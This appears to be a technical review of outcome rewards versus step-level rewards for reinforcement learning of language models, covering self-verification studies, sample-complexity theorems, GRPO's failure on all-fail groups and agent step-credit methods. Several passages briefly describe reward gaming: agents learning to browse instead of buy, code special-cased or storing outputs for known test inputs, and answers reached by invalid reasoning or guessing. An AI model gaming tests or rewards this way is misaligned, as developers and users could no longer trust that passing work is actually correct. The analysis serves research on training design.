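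*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined those earlier checks by having GPT-5 classify the steps of four reasoning models. About 85–95% of rechecks of intermediate results only confirmed them. At that rate, a solution with 20 rechecks would still contain one to three that fixed something, which could decide whether the answer is right. The models also reflected more often on the easier problems than on the AIME contests, so how often they check doesn't seem to depend very closely on how much a problem needs it. Suppressing rechecks judged unnecessary from past experience cut token use by up to 20.3% with little effect on accuracy. Many rechecks are redundant, but the experiment left the promising ones in place. It is also unclear how many of the confirmations approved a wrong step.

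Planting an error gives a cleaner test because the researcher knows there is something to find. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to the same error in their own output and in text from outside. It reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, which is roughly how often models failed to correct an error in their own output that they could correct elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Ordinary models are therefore often able to correct their own errors but don't check for them.

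Outcome training might supply that habit. *Self-Correction Bench* found that several reasoning models, given an error in their own output, most often continue with a word such as "wait". Kou and colleagues' OLMo-3 run, described earlier, also suggests this. But stopping to look isn't always enough. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that four ordinary instruction-tuned models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was.

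Chen and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test of training. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite partial solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, then asked models to continue from there. Training on answers improved the success rate only marginally over the untrained model, while training the model to judge its own solutions improved it much more. The planted mistakes may be unlike those a model makes itself, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the result can't settle the question for large reasoning models. It does suggest that rewarding answers is a slow way to teach small models to correct errors.

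### Rewarding the check itself

Chen and colleagues trained models to judge their own solutions. Each model wrote solutions, an answer checker marked them, and the model was then rewarded for correctly judging whether a given solution was right, but never for solving a problem. Training batches contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that always gave the same verdict would have been right only half the time.

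These models became better judges of other models' solutions, improving by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points from the smallest to the largest. They also solved problems about as well as models trained on answers, with average accuracies of 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest used about a quarter of the tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, slightly better than training on answers alone at every size.

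Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, start from the complaint that outcome-trained models are overconfident and often accept their own wrong solutions. Their method has the model write a solution and a verdict on it in one pass, which takes 51–71% of the training time of earlier methods. Provided that the format is correct, the reward depends on both parts:

| | Model calls its answer right | Model calls its answer wrong |
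|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

Pan and colleagues report better solving and self-verification than earlier methods at three model sizes. However, their reward doesn't fully encourage the model to admit doubt. If the model's chance of being right is p, calling the answer right earns p on average and calling it wrong earns 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p). The first is larger whenever p is above one third, so a model that is 60% sure its answer is wrong still earns more on average by calling it right. Raising the reward for admitting a wrong answer from 0.25 to 0.5 would move the threshold to one half, but a model with a poor chance of success would then earn as much by giving up and calling its answer wrong as by trying.

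## How many more samples outcome rewards need

Even if outcome rewards can teach everything that step-level feedback can, they might need far more attempts to do it. A lock with a ten-digit code shows why people expect this. If the lock shows which digits are right, ten tries are enough, because trying all 0s, then all 1s, and so on up to all 8s identifies every digit, and the tenth try opens the lock. If the lock only opens or stays shut, finding the code can take 10 billion tries, and every extra digit multiplies that number by ten.

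Now suppose the lock shows how many digits are right but not which ones. The user still gets only one number per try, but fewer than 100 tries are enough, because the user can change one digit at a time and watch the count. The number of extra samples that outcome feedback requires therefore depends on how the outcome combines the steps. In published theorems, the increase ranges from a modest factor to an exponential one, largely because the theorems make different assumptions about how the steps are combined and which attempts the learner has seen.

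### Fitting step rewards to totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie analyse a case like the counting lock. Each step has a true reward, but the learner gets a fixed collection of attempts with only the total reward for each, scaled to between 0 and 1. The learner chooses from a set of candidate scorers, each of which gives a reward to every possible step. It picks the scorer whose step rewards, added up over each attempt, have the smallest squared error against the observed totals.

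Theorem 1 is about using the fitted scorer to predict a solver's average total reward. Up to a constant factor, the prediction is off by at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ n)

The symbols mean:

- H is the number of steps in an attempt.
- n is the number of attempts in the collection.
- |R| is the number of candidate scorers, one of which must be exactly right.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails, which the user can set.
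- C is coverage, here the largest factor by which the solver takes any step, from any state, more often than the solver that produced the collection did.

To keep the error below ε, n must be about H³ × C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ ε², leaving out a constant factor. With ten steps (H = 10), C = 2, 1,000 candidate scorers (|R| = 1,000), δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2 million attempts. Doubling the number of steps to twenty multiplies this by eight, to about 16 million.

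These are upper limits, and nobody has shown that the cubic growth is unavoidable. Even a learner that sees the step rewards can need C ÷ ε² attempts, which is 200 here. The theorem therefore allows outcome data to be thousands of times less efficient in this example, but it rules out exponential growth with the number of steps, provided that C stays small.

A developer can use the fitted scorer to fill in the missing step rewards and then run any learning method that needs them. The theorem is therefore an argument against collecting step labels, but not against step scorers, since this approach builds a PRM from outcomes. The theorem also doesn't show that GRPO, which fits no such scorer, is equally efficient. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any gap between outcome and step feedback in practice probably comes from the algorithms, and the gains of VinePPO and GRAIL over GRPO are consistent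 with this.

### Why errors that cancel can't stay hidden

A fitted scorer could be wrong about individual steps and still get the totals right if its errors cancel. The theorem holds because such errors become detectable or harmless when many attempts pass through the same state.

Suppose two openings of the pens problem both reach "42 pens remain". Opening A multiplies 5 by 12 and subtracts 18, while opening B takes away one and a half boxes, which leaves three and a half. Ending X then divides 42 by 6, and ending Y counts up in sixes. Suppose also that the scorer overrates A by 0.3, but its totals are right for A followed by X, A followed by Y, and B followed by X. It must then underrate X and Y by 0.3 each and overrate B by 0.3. Its total for B followed by Y is therefore also right, even if the collection contains no such attempt.

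The change-of-measure lemma generalizes this example. Let f be the fitted scorer's total error on an attempt. Up to a constant factor, the average size of f for a new solver is at most

√(H³ × C × average of f² in the collection)

The proof starts with states that appear often in the collection. The errors must add up to nearly the same amount on every route into such a state, and likewise on every route out. Otherwise the totals would vary and the fit would be visibly poor. States that break this rule are rare in the collection, and the new solver visits them at most C times as often. Most of its attempts therefore avoid them, so its errors don't build up.

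Without the lemma, the collection would have to cover whole attempts. Suppose the original solver chose at random between two options at each step, the new one always takes the first, and the state doesn't record earlier choices. The new solver takes each of its steps twice as often as the original, so C is 2, but it produces its one complete attempt 2^H times as often. A simpler bound, based on whole attempts, has 2^H in place of H³ × C. For ten steps the simpler bound is smaller, at 1,024 against 2,000, but for twenty steps it is about a million against 16,000.

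### What the theorem leaves out

When a model writes token by token, its state contains everything it has written so far, so dividing 42 by 6 after opening A is a different step from dividing 42 by 6 after opening B. The scorer could then rate the two steps differently, and the three observed combinations would no longer determine the fourth.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They write that, at the level of tokens, step coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. If a new solver made each of 500 tokens in an attempt 2% more probable than the original did, C would be at least about 20,000. A scorer might treat texts with the same meaning alike, but the theorem would then apply only if the solver's next steps also depended only on that meaning.

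The number of candidate scorers, |R|, is another difficulty. For a scorer with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, log |R| is about 78 billion, so the formula shows only how the number of attempts grows and can't give a realistic number for a large network. It is also impossible to check that any setting of those parameters matches the true reward exactly.

The most important limit for this debate is that the outcome must be a sum of step rewards. Whether every step is valid is not such a sum. In an example from *The Critical Horizon*, each of 100 steps is valid 99% of the time. Attempts then average 99 valid steps, but only 37% of them have every step valid.

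One can write this requirement as a sum by making every step reward 0 except the last, which is 1 if every step was valid. But these step rewards add no information to the outcome, so they wouldn't help with the lock that only opens or stays shut. Labels showing which digits are right would help, but Theorem 1 doesn't compare outcomes with labels of that kind. Adding a running record of validity to the state doesn't solve this, because the learner sees the state and so would in effect see step labels. Since the human labels in PRM800K mark whether each step is valid, the theorem doesn't show that outcomes could replace them without many more samples.

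*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) extends the theory to outcomes that combine steps in ways other than summing them. Learning from a fixed dataset can still be tractable for these outcomes, and the paper defines two coefficients that indicate when it is.

### Learning from fresh attempts

Reinforcement learning usually generates new attempts as the solver improves, which Theorem 1 doesn't cover. The same three researchers and Fan Chen give a method for this case in a follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025). Ignoring logarithms, it needs on the order of C_cov × d × H³ ÷ ε² attempts, where d is roughly the number of parameters. C_cov, the coverability, is the smallest C that an ideal collection of attempts could achieve against every solver under consideration. It is a property of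 the problem and doesn't depend on anyone's data. The bound is within a factor of about H of the bound for a comparable method that uses step rewards.

The method has to fit the step rewards and the predicted values together. Fitting the step rewards first and then using them to explore can, in the worst case, never succeed, because a bad fit can keep the solver from making the attempts that would correct it. The method also needs a value model flexible enough to represent every update to its predictions.

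Chen and colleagues drop that second requirement when each step has only one possible result. Plain text generation meets this condition, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. Tool use may not, since the same search or program can return different results. The simpler method's bound grows as H⁴.

The same paper also proves that learning from outcome rewards can take exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. It constructs a set of two-step problems in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. With step rewards, a learner needs about d² ÷ ε² attempts. With outcome rewards alone, the number of attempts needed to get within 0.1 of the best possible reward three times out of four grows exponentially with d. Long attempts can't explain the difference, because each problem has only two steps.

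Learning from the total reward is hard because the total hides a simple structure that is visible in the separate step rewards. Chen and colleagues show that it is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward can be flat almost everywhere and rise only near one hidden direction. The number of directions to try grows exponentially with d, though a learner with step rewards can sometimes use their structure to avoid trying them all. This exponential growth is compatible with the positive result, which is useful only when coverability is small.

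*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds a similar divide for language models. If the base model already has a reasonable probability of giving a correct response, outcome rewards can improve it in a manageable number of iterations. If the model does little better than choosing tokens at random, the number of iterations needed may grow exponentially with the length of the response. A PRM that checks the response after every token eases this problem, just as a combination lock would be easier to open if it confirmed each digit.

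### Signals that fade over a long attempt

In *The Critical Horizon*, Seyed Emadi argues that outcomes reveal very little about the early steps of a long attempt. A good step can be followed by a mistake and a bad one by a correction, so later steps blur the difference between them. Emadi assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference. Telling a good step from a bad one by outcomes then takes at least roughly

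1 ÷ (η^k × Δ²)

attempts, where k is the number of steps left before the outcome and Δ² measures the difference right after the step. With Δ² = 0.1 and a million outcomes, a learner can evaluate steps up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of attempts adds fewer than seven steps at η = 0.9.

If about half of attempts succeed, a step at the edge of the 110-step range changes the success rate by only about 0.05 percentage points. Missing one such step therefore matters very little, although the losses from missing many could add up.

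The result is very sensitive to η. If errors are rarely repaired, η can be close to 1. At 0.99, the same million outcomes would reach back about 1,150 steps. Early errors are easy to detect when success requires every step to be valid. In the 100-step example, a wrong first step lowers the chance of success from 37% to zero. Ten attempts with a valid first step would all fail only about 1% of the time, so a few attempts with each first step would usually reveal the difference.

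The lower bound also applies to a test that uses only whether attempts succeeded. A learner that uses the full text of the attempts can first learn which late states tend to lead to success, then evaluate earlier steps by which states they lead to.

Emadi adds that sampling in parallel helps less than it seems to. If the results of different attempts have a correlation of ρ, any number of them gives at most as much information as 1 ÷ ρ independent attempts, so with ρ = 0.1 a thousand attempts would give about as much as ten. But a fixed model's continuations of the same text are independent draws. Pooling attempts at easy and hard problems does make results correlate, although GRPO largely removes that effect by comparing each attempt with others at the same problem.

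No journal appears on the manuscript's title page, and several of its citations are still question marks, so it is probably an unreviewed draft.

### A ratio for training verifiers

Guo (2026) claims in *The Deterministic Horizon* that, for solutions with n steps, training on outcome labels takes about n ÷ ln n times as many examples as training on step labels. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. It applies when different models can give the same answers with the same frequency while reasoning differently, which is true of most language models.

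The theorem applies to training a verifier to judge whether a finished solution reaches the right answer, not to training a solver. A developer with an answer checker doesn't need such a verifier during training. Guo asserts that the ratio also holds for reinforcement learning with step rewards, but doesn't prove this separately.

The 6.7 is computed from the formula, although the thesis calls it measured at one point. The measured ratio is 4.8 ± 0.3, from MATH solutions averaging 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4 for that length, or about 4.1 after adjusting for mistakes in the step labels. The agreement is reasonable, but a result for one average length can't show how the ratio grows with the number of steps. A ratio of n ÷ 3 would also give 4.8 at that length, and 33 for 100 steps.

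A more serious problem is that the proof doesn't show that outcome labels are worse at all. Its appendix derives a minimum for how much larger the error from outcome labels must be than the error from step labels, given T training examples, but this minimum is of order 1 ÷ log T, which falls towards zero as T grows. The appendix's estimates of the examples required are slightly lower for outcome labels than for step labels when the target error is small. The appendix then gives a ratio of T ÷ log T, which doesn't follow from those estimates and uses the number of examples where the main theorem uses the number of steps.

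*The Deterministic Horizon* is a doctoral thesis submitted to the University of Hong Kong in May 2026, so examiners review it rather than journal referees. The measured ratio of 4.8 is more useful evidence than the theorem, at least for training verifiers on problems like those in MATH.

### Which assumptions fit language models

The theorems are compatible because they apply under different conditions. Guo points out that the n ÷ ln n ratio, even if it held, would be far below the H³ that Theorem 1 allows. The exponential results describe problems with poor coverage. Emadi says that C grows exponentially with the number of steps in the setting of *The Critical Horizon*, which would make Theorem 1's limit useless there.

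None of these settings fully matches the training of a language model on checked answers:

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Does it hold for language models trained on checked answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Different attempts pass through the same states | Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, to keep C small | Rarely for exact text, more often for meaning |
| The outcome is a sum of step rewards | Jia, Rakhlin and Xie; Chen and colleagues | Only if the whole reward comes at the last step |
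| The collection of attempts is fixed | Jia, Rakhlin and Xie | No, training generates new ones |
| Each step has one possible result | Chen and colleagues, for the simpler method | Yes for plain text, not always with tools |
| Later steps blur the effects of earlier ones | Emadi | To some extent, since models can repair errors |
| The learner is training a verifier | Guo | No, the answer checker already does this job |

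The gaps measured in experiments, such as the sixfold speed-up Setlur and colleagues got from step rewards, are much smaller than the worst cases. But the models in those experiments could already solve some of the problems.

Success rates help explain why outcome training can work on long texts even though exact texts rarely recur. Covering every possible solver would take an enormous collection, but Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove a version of their result in which the collection only has to cover the best solver. Suppose a model solves the pens problem one time in four, and a new solver produces only the model's successful attempts, in the same proportions. The new solver always succeeds, and it produces each of those attempts four times as often as the model did, so C is 4 however long the attempts are.

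In general, C for such a solver is 1 divided by the original success rate. If the original model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, C is 1,000, and if it never solves the problem, C is infinite. This suggests that the success rate is a better guide than the length of the text to how much sampling is enough, though it doesn't guarantee that GRPO will find the solver efficiently.

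## What happens when no sampled attempt succeeds

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An attempt with one slip in its last line gets the same zero advantage as one that is nonsense throughout. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from then provide no signal.

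GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, so when every attempt fails and gets the same reward, there is no training signal. A developer could skip the subtraction and give every failure a reward of −1. That would make all the sampled attempts less likely, but the rewards would contain no information about which other attempts would be better.

### How quickly successes disappear

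If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a success (1 − 0.999¹⁶), while a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance. R1-Zero's training sampled about 333,000 groups of 16. If every problem had stayed this hard throughout training, about 5,300 of those groups would still have included a success. At one success in ten million attempts, the entire run would more likely than not have had no successes.

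Long solutions easily have success rates this low. Suppose a solution takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. All 20 are right with probability 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, so one success takes about 1,250 attempts, or 25,000 steps. With a perfect step checker, the model could retry each step until it passed. Each step would take 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 tries on average, and the whole solution would take about 29.

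Retries can help even when the checker is imperfect. If it accepts every right step and 30% of wrong ones, an accepted step is right 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 89% of the time, and all 20 steps are right 9% of the time, over a hundred times the original rate.

Other assumptions matter more:

- Steps are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands a theorem may fail the same step on every retry. On the other hand, a model that can repair its own slips succeeds more often than 0.08% of the time.
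- The calculation assumes that every right step leads towards the answer, although valid steps can be useless.
- Retrying is a way to search for a solution, and ordinary training with step rewards doesn't do it. Without retries, the model gets only 2.3 steps right on average before its first mistake, so it would have to learn the early steps before it got much practice at the later ones.

The scorer also needs information that the failed attempts don't contain. A scorer that measures progress by sampling continuations from each step, as Setlur and colleagues' does, would give every step a value of 0 on a problem the model can't solve. Such a scorer can help only if it generalizes from other problems or if a stronger model writes the continuations. A judge that evaluates the steps directly doesn't have this limitation.

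### New abilities or more frequent old ones

If outcome rewards teach nothing until an attempt succeeds, perhaps they can only make a model's rare successes more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pass@k before and after outcome training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, on mathematics, code and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

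Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on grade-school problems the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They also report that the base model assigned a high probability to solutions written by the trained model, which suggests that it could have written them. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems and the measure averages over all the tokens in a solution. If a 1,000-token solution depends on an idea introduced by one token, and the base model gives that token a probability of one in a thousand, the token changes the measure by less than 1%.

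A model can also learn to solve new problems while its pass@k falls, because the score combines gains with losses. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked gains and losses separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on its answers and followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Chance could account for part of this. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the problem could easily look unsolvable at first and solvable later without any learning.

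A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is harder to attribute to chance. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, giving each attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's mean. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, although this training never reinforced a right answer. Lowering the probability of common wrong attempts raises the probability of others, including right ones that the model hardly ever made. This can't work if the model has almost no chance of making a right attempt to begin with. *AGPO* (2026) similarly warns that penalties alone provide too little signal when the model starts out weak or the range of possible solutions is vast.

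Chen and colleagues used this result to design a training method that gives most weight to groups in which every attempt fails and skips problems that the model already solves in at least half of its attempts. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% for the base model to 63.3%, a gain of three problems, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. Its main benefit is that it avoids GRPO's losses, though its accuracy on the first attempt is slightly lower.

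Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA attribute some of the apparent limits to sampling too little. In *BroRL*, they started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of training with 16 attempts per problem, and it improved again with 512. Their theory also suggests why GRPO loses rare solutions. When training reinforces the correct attempts in a group, correct attempts missing from the group can lose probability, and larger groups miss fewer of them. Yue and colleagues had raised the group size only from 8 to 32, which helped slightly but still left the trained model behind its base at large k. *BroRL* shows that the plateau wasn't final, but it doesn't show that the model overtook its base at large k.

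The dispute was still open in 2026. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that outcome training applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It suggests that gains at large k disappear when earlier fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. That can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because their mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Studies of the networks' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end, whereas *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes what a model tends to output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Neither finding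 settles the dispute, because a change in internal features isn't the same as a change in which problems the model can solve.

Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts to allow before calling a problem "beyond the base model", since a language model gives every text some probability. Yue and colleagues are probably right that ordinary GRPO mostly makes existing successes more frequent, and Chen and colleagues are probably right that it also lets the model solve some new problems. A developer who cares about accuracy on the first attempt trains mostly to turn one-in-a-thousand successes into reliable ones. The experiments compare outcome training with the base model, so they don't show that a PRM would do any better.

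### Long agent tasks

The 20-step calculation seems to fit agents especially well, since one task can take dozens of actions. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent has 50 steps to do a household task described in text, such as finding a cup, heating it and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches an instruction. In the first round of training, the model made eight attempts at each task, and all eight failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks.

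Their method, DM-PRM, gets its step scores from a commercial "decision model", which answers yes/no questions with a probability. It receives the task and a log of the agent's actions and their results, and for each step it estimates the probability that the step made progress. Fan and colleagues didn't train it or give it step labels. The method then compares each score with the others from the same task:

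step credit = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

advantage = outcome advantage + w × step credit

The weight w is 1 for ALFWorld and 0.3 for WebShop. Suppose the scores in an ALFWorld group where every attempt fails have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Opening the fridge, which scores 0.40, gets a credit of +1.25, and an action with no effect, which scores 0.05, gets −0.5. The outcome advantage is zero for both, but the difference in credit still trains the model to prefer opening the fridge.

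GiGPO, one of the methods Fan and colleagues compare it with, also gives credit to individual steps, but derives that credit only from outcomes. It finds attempts that pass through the same state, such as the same shop page, and compares how they end.

| Training | Source of step credit | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
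| GRPO | None | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | Outcomes | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | Decision model | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | Both | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |

DM-PRM adds 13 to 29 points to GRPO. It also learns faster than GiGPO, passing 80% on ALFWorld's validation tasks after 70 rounds instead of 120. In familiar rooms, however, GiGPO achieves 20 of the 23.7 points gained without any step scorer, and DM-PRM's remaining lead could be chance. Its lead in new rooms is statistically clear. Most of the WebShop test goals also appear in training. On goals not used in training, DM-PRM raised success from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run of each method.

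GraphGPO, a method published in 2026, extends GiGPO's approach by linking the states from a task's attempts into a graph and crediting each step by how close it gets to a success. Fan and colleagues compared the methods on WebShop using GraphGPO's own software. GRPO reached 65.8%, GraphGPO 73.8% and GRPO with DM-PRM 74.9%, so GraphGPO's outcome-based credit came within about a point of the decision model. Adding DM-PRM to GraphGPO raised its score to 75.9%.

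The model was also more likely to solve these tasks than the first-round failures suggest. Its starting success rate on ALFWorld was 7.6%. If every task were equally hard, eight attempts at a task would all fail 53% of the time, which is close to the 9 in 16 observed. With 64 attempts, that would fall to 0.6%. Some kinds of task were harder than average, but the model could learn even those. It completed none of the heating tasks in its evaluation before training, and 74.7% of them after training with GRPO. It had probably learned much of what it needed from successes on other household tasks.

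The decision model seems able to find useful steps in failed attempts. Fan and colleagues examined the 3,600 steps in the nine ALFWorld groups where every attempt failed. Going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object made up 21% of all steps, but 93% of the tenth of steps given the most credit. This is partly because the decision model was instructed to count searching new places and picking up needed objects as progress. Nobody independently labelled which steps were useful. The faster learning is better evidence that the scores are informative.

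Two of the experiments show how easily step credit can reward the wrong behavior. When a simple rule rewarded any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, the agent learned to look around and examine things. After 60 rounds it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 37.1% for GRPO. On WebShop, the decision model's scores at first taught the agent to browse more and buy less. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored 0.08 on average while searching scored 0.46. Within three rounds, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

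### Remedies that need no step scorer

Training on easier problems first can raise the success rate in the 20-step example. A five-step problem with the same kinds of step has a success rate of 0.7⁵ = 17%, so 16 attempts include at least one success 95% of the time. If practice on such problems raises the reliability of each step from 70% to 90%, the success rate on the 20-step problem rises from 0.08% to 12%, which is high enough for outcome rewards to work. This method requires easier problems that use the same skills. A model can generate them, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that generated tasks help only if they remain solvable, varied and relevant.

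Partial solutions achieve something similar with the hard problem itself. If the model starts from a correct solution to the first 15 steps, it has five left to complete and succeeds 17% of the time. Once it succeeds reliably from there, training can move the starting point back to step 10, and eventually to the beginning. Cai and colleagues describe earlier work on this approach, called a reverse curriculum. It requires at least one correct solution, which many datasets of hard problems include, so it can't be used on unsolved problems. Hints require less information, perhaps only the name of a useful theorem, but the model then has to learn to solve problems without them. Otherwise it may come to rely on information it won't have. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, for example, a model cited a reference solution that wasn't in its prompt.

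Cai and colleagues combine worked solutions with a choice of suitable problems. They first give the model 256 attempts at each problem to see which it can solve. A stronger model then writes solutions to ten problems that the first model rarely solves and ten that it doesn't solve at all, and they fine-tune the first model on these solutions. Next they train it with GRPO on a range of problems, including enough solvable ones to provide a signal. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base model's across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while ordinary outcome training left it 0.5 points below. The method doesn't learn from outcomes alone, because the stronger model's solutions supply information about steps, but it needs solutions to about 20 problems per round and no PRM.

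Code often allows partial credit. A program that passes six of ten tests can earn 0.6, so programs that all fail can still get different rewards. This works if programs that pass more tests are usually closer to correct, but special-case code that passes the simple tests and could never pass the rest would also earn credit. A mathematics problem with a single numerical answer doesn't allow partial credit unless someone splits it into parts with their own answers.

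Larger groups are the simplest remedy, but they help only by adding attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 512 has a 40% chance of including a success, against 1.6% for a group of 16. But 32 groups of 16 contain the same number of attempts and have the same 40% chance. At a success rate of one in ten million, even 512 attempts are almost certain to all fail.

A step scorer is therefore only one of several possible sources of the information that an all-fail group lacks. It looks most attractive for long agent tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of time or compute and the log of actions makes progress fairly easy to judge. It could be the only practical option for a long problem with no known solution, no easier versions and no partial score, if it could judge steps towards an answer that nobody had found. DM-PRM's experiments don't test that case, because GRPO learned most of the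 same tasks from outcomes alone.

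## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Outcome training rewards a model for invalid reasoning when that reasoning happens to reach the right answer. It also gives the model no reward to learn from when every attempt fails.

More sampling doesn't reduce the share of right answers that come from wrong reasoning. Suppose a problem has a one-digit answer. A model reasons validly and answers correctly in 2% of attempts. In the other 98% it reasons invalidly, but still gets the right answer 10% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the answer checker rewards 20 valid ones and 98 invalid ones, so 83% of the rewarded attempts are invalid. In a million attempts it rewards 20,000 valid ones and 98,000 invalid ones, so the share is still 83%.

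### Why valid reasoning can still gain ground

People who favour outcome rewards can reply that training responds to success rates. In this example, valid reasoning succeeds every time and invalid reasoning one time in ten. The average reward is 0.118, so under GRPO without division by the standard deviation, every correct answer gets an advantage of +0.882, whether or not its reasoning was valid. But nine in ten invalid attempts fail and get −0.118, so the average advantage for invalid reasoning is −0.018.

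Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this for large groups of attempts. If a share p of attempts reason validly, valid reasoning succeeds with probability α and invalid reasoning with probability β, then the average advantages are:

- valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ
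- invalid reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training makes valid reasoning more common.

The theorem assigns a single success rate to all invalid reasoning, but some invalid reasoning succeeds every time on a particular problem. A model that answers 7 to every question always gets the pens problem right, so training on that problem rewards the habit as much as it rewards valid reasoning. Detecting the habit requires problems with other answers.

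A simplified form of training shows how much the variety of problems matters. Suppose that in each round the model learns to reproduce its rewarded attempts in the same proportions. If each round uses new problems, on which guessing still works 10% of the time, the share of valid attempts rises from 2% to 17%, then to 67% and 95%. If the model practises a single problem instead, every attempt after the first round repeats one that reached the right answer. Checking answers can then no longer separate valid reasoning from luck, and the valid share stays at 17%.

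The reply therefore works best when answers are hard to guess and the problems are varied enough that a shortcut fails on many of them. For code, it needs thorough tests, because a program that stores the outputs for three known inputs will pass a test suite that contains only those three.

### How easy answers are to guess

Multiple-choice questions are the obvious weak case. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance that flawed reasoning picks the right option as

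(1 − λ)s + λ ÷ n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to pick the right option for some other bad reason, such as the rest looking silly. With λ = 0.5, s = 0.6 and four options, the chance is 43%. Adding six more options lowers it to 35%, while making the four options convincing enough to bring s down to 0.2 lowers it to 23%.

Experiments with multiple-choice training questions show that weak wrong options do harm. Two models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were trained on questions with one right and one wrong option, then tested on questions with ten options. When the wrong option in training was the least tempting available, Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 49.4%. When it was the most tempting, they scored 47.0% and 53.2%. Choosing the wrong option at random worked almost as well, so avoiding obviously wrong options matters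 most. The developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 avoid the problem by discarding multiple-choice questions or rewriting them without options.

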